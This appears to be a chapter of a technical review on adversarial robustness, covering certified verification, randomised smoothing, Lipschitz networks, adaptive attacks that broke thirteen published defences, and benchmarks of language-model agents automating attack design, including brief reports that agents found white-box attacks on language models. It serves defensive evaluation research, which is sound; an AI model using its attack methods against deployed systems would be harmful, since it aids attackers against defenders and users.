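A verifier can avoid the mistake in the two-unit example by writing each unit as a linear expression in the inputs. The x₁ terms then cancel, and the verifier finds the true minimum of 0.1. The method is no longer exact when the budget allows a ReLU to be either on or off, because no single linear expression fits both cases. *Branch and bound* splits such a unit into its two cases and bounds each separately. With 30 such units, there may be over a billion combinations. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and all known methods can take exponential time.

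Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound, on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 teacher. The verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds, although the teacher kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Some of those images may well have been safe, but the verifier could not prove it in time.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that the loosest bounds give better results in training than tighter ones, because their loss is smoother and easier to minimise. Researchers therefore train with IBP and run the slower verifier only on the finished network.

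### Randomised smoothing

The methods so far follow the calculation through every layer, which limits the size of network they can handle. *Randomised smoothing* uses only the network's answers, so it works with any classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses.

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
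2. Classify the copies and take the most common label.
3. From the vote, calculate a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If p is above 0.5, return the label with the certified L2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and an attacker who changes the input by δ moves the centre of that cloud. The old and new clouds overlap, so a label that wins almost every vote in the old one must win many in the new one. To find the radius, the defender needs to know the smallest share of votes the label could win in the new cloud.

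The base classifier could be anything, so the proof assumes the worst one. Such a classifier gives the winning label to exactly those noisy images that become rarest after the move, which are the ones farthest back from the direction of δ. To have total probability p around x, they must fill the region where the noise along δ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Once the attacker has moved the cloud, the same region has probability

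Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. If the attacker changes the image by 1.0, the label still gets at least 63% of the votes. If the attacker changes it by 1.5, the label's share could fall to 25%.

Since p is estimated from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender chooses in advance. The usual settings are 10,000 copies and a chance of 0.1%. If 9,900 of the copies agree, the defender has to use a value slightly below 0.99 for p, which reduces the radius to about 1.11. Even if all 10,000 agree, the defender can only assume that p is at least 0.9993, so with σ = 0.5 no image can get a radius above 1.60. Using 100,000 copies would raise this limit only to 1.91.

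Adding more noise increases the largest perturbation the guarantee can cover but makes the images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with an existing smoothed classifier.

| Noise σ | Certified at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 0% |
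| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 7.3% |

Their method picks the noise level for each image separately. The proof therefore also requires that the attacker can't change which level the system picks, so they smooth the network that makes this choice as well as the classifier. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. Newer systems instead use a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. This resembles the diffusion purifiers described earlier, but the vote over thousands of copies makes a proof possible.

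### Why an L2 certificate may not cover an L∞ budget

An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74. The certified radius of 1.16 is smaller, so it doesn't rule out an attack within the standard L∞ budget. It guarantees the model's prediction only for L∞ changes of up to 1.16/√3,072, or about 5.3/255.

With σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies would give a radius below 1.74. With σ = 1.0, a p of about 0.96 would be enough, but the classifier in the table reached a radius of 1.75 on only 7.3% of images. Networks trained with IBP do far better at this budget because they bound L∞ changes directly.

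### Networks that cannot change quickly

A third approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A network is *L-Lipschitz* if changing its input by some L2 distance changes its logits by at most L times that distance. The gap between two logits then shrinks by at most √2·L per unit of L2 distance. If the top class leads by a margin M, no perturbation smaller than M/(√2·L) can change the predicted class. The defender can compute this guarantee from a single run of the network.

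The margin means little without a known L. Brau and colleagues give an example of a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, yet changing the image by only about 0.07 brings it to the decision boundary. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only about 0.34 on the same image, but that is enough for a certified radius of 0.24.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually far too large. Designers therefore build layers whose constant is 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of a vector unchanged. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion weights. The design doesn't yet extend to transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer this way at radii comparable to those of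 convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Melis and colleagues report certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for the same network. Their adversarially trained teacher has the same seven-layer design, so comparing the two networks shows how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the guarantee.

| Images and L∞ budget | Certified | Same network, AutoAttack | Teacher, AutoAttack | Clean accuracy, certified network | Clean accuracy, teacher |
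|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.1% | 68.4% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.8% | 36.7% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 73.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.2% | 31.1% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.8% |

The highest certified accuracy in the comparison for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 is 40.4%, from SortNet, which uses a special Lipschitz design. The best adversarially trained network has 73.7% accuracy under attack at the same budget.

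Loose proofs explain little of this gap. At 8/255, the true robust accuracy of the network that Melis and colleagues certified must lie between 35.8% and 36.7%, so a perfect verifier could add less than one point. Training for provability has a larger effect. Compared with the teacher, the certified network is about 5 points less accurate under attack and 20 points less accurate on clean images. The largest part of the gap is between the teacher and the record holder, a far bigger network trained on far more images. A better attack could still lower the record.

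Certified networks can benefit from extra data too. Synthetic images raised the certified accuracy of one of Hu and colleagues' networks from 43.3% to 54.9% at an L2 radius of 108/255. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which doubling the training set added about five points. More data may therefore narrow the gap, but each further gain of that size would require doubling the training set again.

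Most other current results use L2 distance. The smoothing figures below come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), in which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues trained the classifier on the images that the denoiser reconstructs worst.

| Images | L2 radius | Lipschitz network (LipNeXt) | Smoothing with a denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | – |
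| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | – | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | – | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | – | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | 64% |

Smoothing has a clear lead on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 in 2019. The newer figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way because the test used only 100 images.

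These ImageNet radii are also small next to the usual attack budget. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of 6.1. A certificate for an L2 radius of 1.0 therefore provides very little information about the L∞ attacks that researchers normally run on ImageNet models, and certified accuracy can't be compared directly with accuracy under those attacks.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

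In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) fear that users will take the word "guarantee" at face value and neglect other protections, so that certificates become "security theater". They accept that certificates bring a partial improvement, but expect complacency to outweigh it. Their support for this is mainly an analogy with privacy guarantees that companies use as advertising, so it is a reasonable worry more than a finding, and weaker than their technical points.

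A certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which can certify everything but is useless. An altered image can also have a certificate, so a user can't conclude from the certificate that nobody has tampered with the image. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of attacks on smoothed classifiers by the certified radius around the altered image.

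Suppose an image has a certified radius of 1.0 and the attacker can't have changed it by more than 0.5. The user can still conclude that the model would have given the original image the same label, because the original lies within the certified region. An adversarial example can have a certificate that large only if the attacker exceeded the assumed limit of 0.5.

The choice of budget is crucial, and Cullen and colleagues doubt that the usual distances match real threats. An attacker who rotates an image or works in a different norm may leave the certified region with a change that nobody notices. One response is to certify a distance that better fits the threat, as in the text classifier Brau and colleagues describe, whose certificates are measured in edits such as inserting or replacing a character. Changing the distance doesn't help when the attacker has no limit, as with malware that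 can carry any amount of harmless padding.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers, who can skip searching the region where no adversarial example exists. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. That may slow down an outsider, but a white-box attacker can compute the certificates anyway. The guarantee inside the region still holds.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card, so a service would need about 163 such cards to certify a million images a day. Cullen and colleagues point out that the model can process the noisy copies in parallel and that they need no more memory than the model. A service can also answer from about 100 copies and save the full procedure for cases that need a certificate. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture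 Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based smoothing on ImageNet, though it certifies fewer images.

Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate too high for security. Reducing it is easier than they suggest, at least when the vote is unanimous. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, cutting the chance to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 1.60 to 1.50.

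Inputs without a certificate are harder to handle. A smoothed classifier abstains when its lower limit on p is below 0.5, as in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), and a cautious user might also reject any answer whose radius is smaller than the attacker's budget. A mail filter that blocks all the rejected files stops legitimate mail, one that lets them through makes evasion easier, and one that sends them to people for review lets an attacker overwhelm the reviewers.

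Attackers can cause such rejections, because changing an image by 0.5 can reduce its radius by up to 0.5. In the results of Hedayatnia and colleagues, 62.8% of CIFAR-10 images have a correct label and a radius of at least 0.5. If the system accepts only images with a radius of at least 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can't make it accept a wrong label for any of that 62.8%, but may get many of them rejected. Only the 46.6% with a radius of at least 1.0 are also safe from rejection. That radius is twice the attacker's budget, and Tramèr's theorem about detectors involves the same factor of two.

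Finally, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the software that issues certificates rounds numbers and may contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a published certifier for Lipschitz networks. The auditors built a model that the software certified on 98.42% of handwritten digits at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes every certified radius too large. The auditors wrote a replacement certifier and formally verified its code.

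## How defences are tested, and how far attack design is automated

Most defences come without a certificate, so the evidence for them consists of attacks that failed. A claim of 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 means that for half the test images, no permitted change produces a wrong answer. Within that budget, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the image. A PGD attack with 100 steps and ten restarts tries 1,000 of them. Any version that fools the classifier shows that the original image isn't robust, however the attacker found it, but if all 1,000 fail, almost all the permitted versions remain untested.

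A successful attack refutes a defence's published accuracy, but not always the idea behind the defence. ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs them before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%. They also found that its classifier, which had been trained on reconstructed images but not on attacks, kept about 10% accuracy by itself. Ordinary training usually leaves a network with no accuracy under attacks with the same perturbation budget, so training on the reconstructed images had made the classifier somewhat more robust.

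### Designing an attack for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Earlier papers on broken defences mostly showed only the final, successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues also describe their first guesses and failures, for thirteen defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences. Their procedure is roughly as follows.

1. Read the paper and the code, and form a guess about why ordinary attacks fail.
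2. Find the part of the defence that does the work.
3. Choose a loss whose maximum would be a successful attack.
4. Run plain gradient descent on that loss, with enough steps for it to settle.
5. If the attack fails, find out why, change it and try again.

The second step matters most for complicated defences. The system that feature matching evaded had four scoring terms, but only one varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%.

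Starting with a simple attack makes the fifth step easier, because a simple attack can fail for fewer reasons. Odd results also help with diagnosis. The designers of another defence reported that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with a loss based on logits. This gap is normally a few percentage points at most, so Tramèr's group inspected the code. The designers' version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so its steps became tiny whenever the classifier was confident.

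### Thirteen defences tested again

Almost no designers tested their defences adaptively in 2017, and about a third did in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues write that nearly all did by 2020, although they found no adaptive analysis in three of the thirteen papers they examined. They still circumvented all thirteen defences using only known techniques. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

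The table gives accuracy under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 for some of the defences not covered earlier.

| Defence | Budget | Reported | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several networks trained to differ | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Several networks combined by an error-correcting code | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
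| Blending the input with other images (Mixup Inference) | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | About 50% | 32% |

The last two figures are little or no better than those for the same kind of network without the extra defence. The network behind Mixup Inference already had 42.5% accuracy under attack, so blending added about one point. A network of ME-Net's design has more than 40% accuracy under attack with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it worse.

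#### k-Winners-Take-All

This defence replaces a network's ReLU units with a rule that keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer's outputs are 2.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.30. The next layer receives (2.00, 1.01, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output by 0.02, the next layer receives (2.00, 0, 1.02, 0), which is a very different input. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump because it accounts only for the units that are currently switched on. The designers made the network discontinuous to make its gradient useless.

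They tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, which use images computed on a separately trained copy and which they considered the strongest black-box attack. But transfer attacks then usually succeeded on less than half of attempts, so such a test could hardly refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the correct class's lead over the other classes along a random direction, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even though the input changed by no more than 0.1%. A gradient calculated on one flat stretch contains no information about the next.

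They therefore estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies at each step, which smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall trend. They describe this as a finite-difference estimate, although the formula they print averages ordinary gradients. After 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image, the ordinary version's accuracy was zero and the adversarially trained version's was 0.16%. The defence had destroyed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, probably because the attack used in training was also too weak to find the harmful changes.

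#### Several networks trained to differ

The new attack on this defence needed hardly any new ideas. The defence combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong classes, so that a single change to the input is less likely to fool them all. Its designers had tested it with three almost identical gradient attacks, each with only ten steps. The table shows the results as Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack's settings one after another.

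| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The different attack repeated | 0% |

PGD moves outwards from the original image. The other attack starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, as label-only attacks do, so the two tend to get stuck on different images.

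### A loss whose maximum means success

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack. To check this, the attacker can imagine an optimiser that always finds the loss's maximum. If the attack could still fail, the loss is inconsistent, and more steps or restarts won't fix it.

EMPIR, another of the thirteen defences, shows how a natural choice of attack objective can be inconsistent. It runs three networks that store their numbers with different precision and takes a majority vote. An attacker might try to raise the average probability that the three networks give to the wrong answer. The following invented example has two classes.

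| Altered image | Probability of the wrong class in each network | Average | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.45, 0.95 | 0.62 | Right, by two to one |
| B | 0.55, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.38 | Wrong, by two to one |

An attack that maximises the average would choose A, which doesn't fool the system. With two classes, the middle of the three probabilities would be a consistent loss, because it exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least two networks are wrong. The middle probability is 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B.

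Tramèr and colleagues knew the average was inconsistent but used it because they wanted to try the simplest attack first. It reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% at 0.1, a budget about three times as large. Checking consistency is therefore most useful when a simple attack fails.

A loss can also be consistent in principle but too hard to optimise. One defence compares an image's features with a fixed vector for each class and picks the class whose vector is closest. Its designers had attacked it with cross-entropy, treating the negative distances as logits. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the loss was almost flat. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. Tramèr's group then replaced cross-entropy with the distance to a wrong class's vector, which works better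 because the classifier uses these distances to decide. Minimising the distance for each wrong class in turn reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

Two parts of a loss can also work against each other. One of the thirteen defences protects speech recognition by transcribing part of a recording separately and checking that this partial transcript matches the start of the full one. An attacker must make both transcripts follow a chosen false sentence. Tramèr and colleagues always succeeded by pushing both towards that sentence. Pushing the partial transcript towards the current full transcript would have conflicted with this goal, because the full transcript is still wrong while the attack is running. The median change to the recording was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the defence.

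### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Part of their evidence is AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks. Its creators had tested it on four of the same defences. On two of these, it succeeded only partially, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to systems that reject suspicious inputs.

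Their more general argument is an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Rounding the pixels, for instance, stops plain PGD. This is a good reason not to trust any fixed list of attacks, whether a person or a program wrote them. Human experts get round the rule by designing a new attack after they see the defence, and the rule doesn't show that a program could never do the same.

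Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the process of designing an attack for a particular defence. They noticed that experts often reuse the same building blocks, so they wrote a program, Adaptive AutoAttack, that searches through combinations of them. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack by trying to remove layers or replace them with smooth stand-ins when it calculates the gradient, as in BPDA. It then builds a sequence of attacks, choosing the settings and loss for each. Each further attack is the one that works best on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. To save time, the program tries many settings on a few images and repeatedly discards the worst three quarters while doubling the number of images.

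On 10 of 24 defended models, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it did about as well or slightly better. The program automates the tedious trial and error, but a person still has to supply the building blocks. Yao and colleagues thought new attacks could not be fully automated, which was reasonable in 2021 because AI agents could not yet read a paper and write working code.

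### AI agents as attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models can do the expert's whole job, from reading a defence's code to producing images that fool it. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises, but only 37% of defences in real research code. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke nearly as many exercises as Claude Opus 4 (75% against 79%), but less than half as many real defences (13% against 30%).

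Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in an earlier version of the paper. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run, even after hours of work, and ended up with 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, plus 24 exercises from a course on testing robustness. They counted a defence as broken if the agent reduced its accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy.

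Under this rule, even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. The best adversarially trained networks keep well over half of their clean accuracy under every known attack, and the researchers included a few defences of this kind. The agents broke 37% of all the defences, some of which may be sound, so they broke at least 37% of the breakable ones.

The agents worked in four stages, and the early results show where they got stuck. These figures are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model on real code at the time.

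| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful repeated attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent began designing an attack. Outdated software was a common obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Agents that program better should avoid most of these failures.

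The later failures are closer to what Tramèr's group had in mind. One agent replaced a step that had no useful derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which doesn't point towards any adversarial example. When a defence masked its gradient, the agents could take steps along it but never worked out how to fix the masking. Giving them the published paper that described how to break the same defence didn't improve their success rate much. This makes it less likely that they succeeded by remembering known attacks, but it also means they couldn't yet follow an expert's written explanation.

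The results come from a much earlier generation of models. The best single model's success rate on real code rose from 21% to 30% between March and July 2025. There seem to be no published results on this benchmark for models released in 2026, which would probably do far better because much of the difficulty was in getting old code to run.

Research on language models supports that expectation. *Claudini* (2026), an ICML paper, reports that AI agents found white-box attack algorithms for language models that beat more than 30 earlier methods. This is strong evidence that attack design can be at least partly automated, though it doesn't show that an agent can diagnose every unfamiliar image defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences for language models, like earlier defences, were much weaker against adaptive attacks than against the fixed tests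 their designers had mostly used.

In 2020, Tramèr and Carlini wrote with colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and both later helped create the benchmark that measures how far agents have got in automating them. The 2020 paper argues that no tool can give a *comprehensive* evaluation. This is still true of agents, as it is of people, because neither can prove that no better attack exists. But if the claim is read as a prediction that attack design would always need a human expert, it looks wrong or soon will be.

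### What a credible claim reports

A robustness claim should name the distance and what the attacker knows, and its budget should make sense for the data. One defence was claimed to keep over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an attacker had changed 55 pixels by any amount, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues fooled it with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about as many as it takes to fool an undefended network. Testing more than one kind of change also helps. In *AUTO-ART*, a toolkit for automated testing, Talluri (2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average robustness over several kinds of change and robustness to the worst of them.

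The main result should come from an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the defence, with an explanation of why its loss function suits that defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving all other attacks to an appendix, where they serve as a check. An adaptive attack that does no better than an ordinary one is probably poorly designed. The adaptive attack in the Mixup Inference paper averaged several altered images, each from a failed attack, and against one adversarially trained network it did about as well as an attack that ignored the defence. Averaging the gradient at every step, as EOT does, would have been more useful.

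Readers also need evidence that the attack had finished and that the results show none of the warning signs of gradient masking. If designers run several attacks, these should work in different ways. Designers should also run a defence that makes random choices repeatedly on unaltered images. One of the thirteen defences misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could have submitted the same image until the defence made a mistake.

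The most informative comparison for a defended network is the same network without the defence, as the results for Mixup Inference and ME-Net show. Designers should publish their attack code as well as the defence. The speech defence's designers had tried an attack very similar to the one that later succeeded every time, but they hadn't released the code, so nobody could find out why theirs had failed.

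Even a test that meets all these conditions requires judgement. Tramèr and colleagues could not fully break the detectors trained on attacks, and they thought a better attack was unlikely to do much more damage. Extra steps and restarts had little effect, and both the defence and their own attack were simple, which left little room for undetected errors. These are good reasons, but they depend on the testers' experience.

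### When attacks become cheap

In the early 2025 tests, an agent's attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At these prices, designers can attack every version of a defence as they develop it, and reviewers can attack the defence before accepting a paper. *Claudini* argues that automated attack search should be the minimum standard for testing defences. That seems right for any defence an agent can run. Lack of time or expertise will no longer be a good reason to test a defence only with PGD.

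Passing such a test is stronger evidence for a defence when the agent is better at finding flaws. If 80 out of 100 new defences have a serious flaw, an agent that finds half of the flaws breaks 40 defences and passes 60, of which 40 are flawed. Passing therefore lowers the chance of a flaw only from 80% to 67%. An agent that finds 90% of the flaws passes 28 defences, of which 8 (29%) are flawed. Testers can estimate an agent's detection rate by running it on defences that experts have already broken, preferably ones published too recently for the agent to have seen the answer during training.

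Repeated testing can make a defence look stronger than it is. A designer who keeps changing a defence until an agent can no longer break it may end up with one that is hard only for that agent to break, as the no-free-lunch rule predicts. The final test therefore needs an attacker that played no part in the design, either a different agent with its own methods or a human expert. The designer should also report how many versions were tried and how much computation the attacker could use.

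Attackers can use the same agents. Some defences have been safe in practice because breaking them took an expert several days and nobody made the effort. That protection disappears when the work costs a few dollars, at least for models whose weights are public or have leaked. The evidence that real attackers rarely compute gradients dates from when this took specialist skill. Attackers who choose the easiest method may start using gradients once an agent can write the attack for them. Agents don't reduce the work of repair as much, because fixing a broken defence often means retraining the network and repeating the tests.
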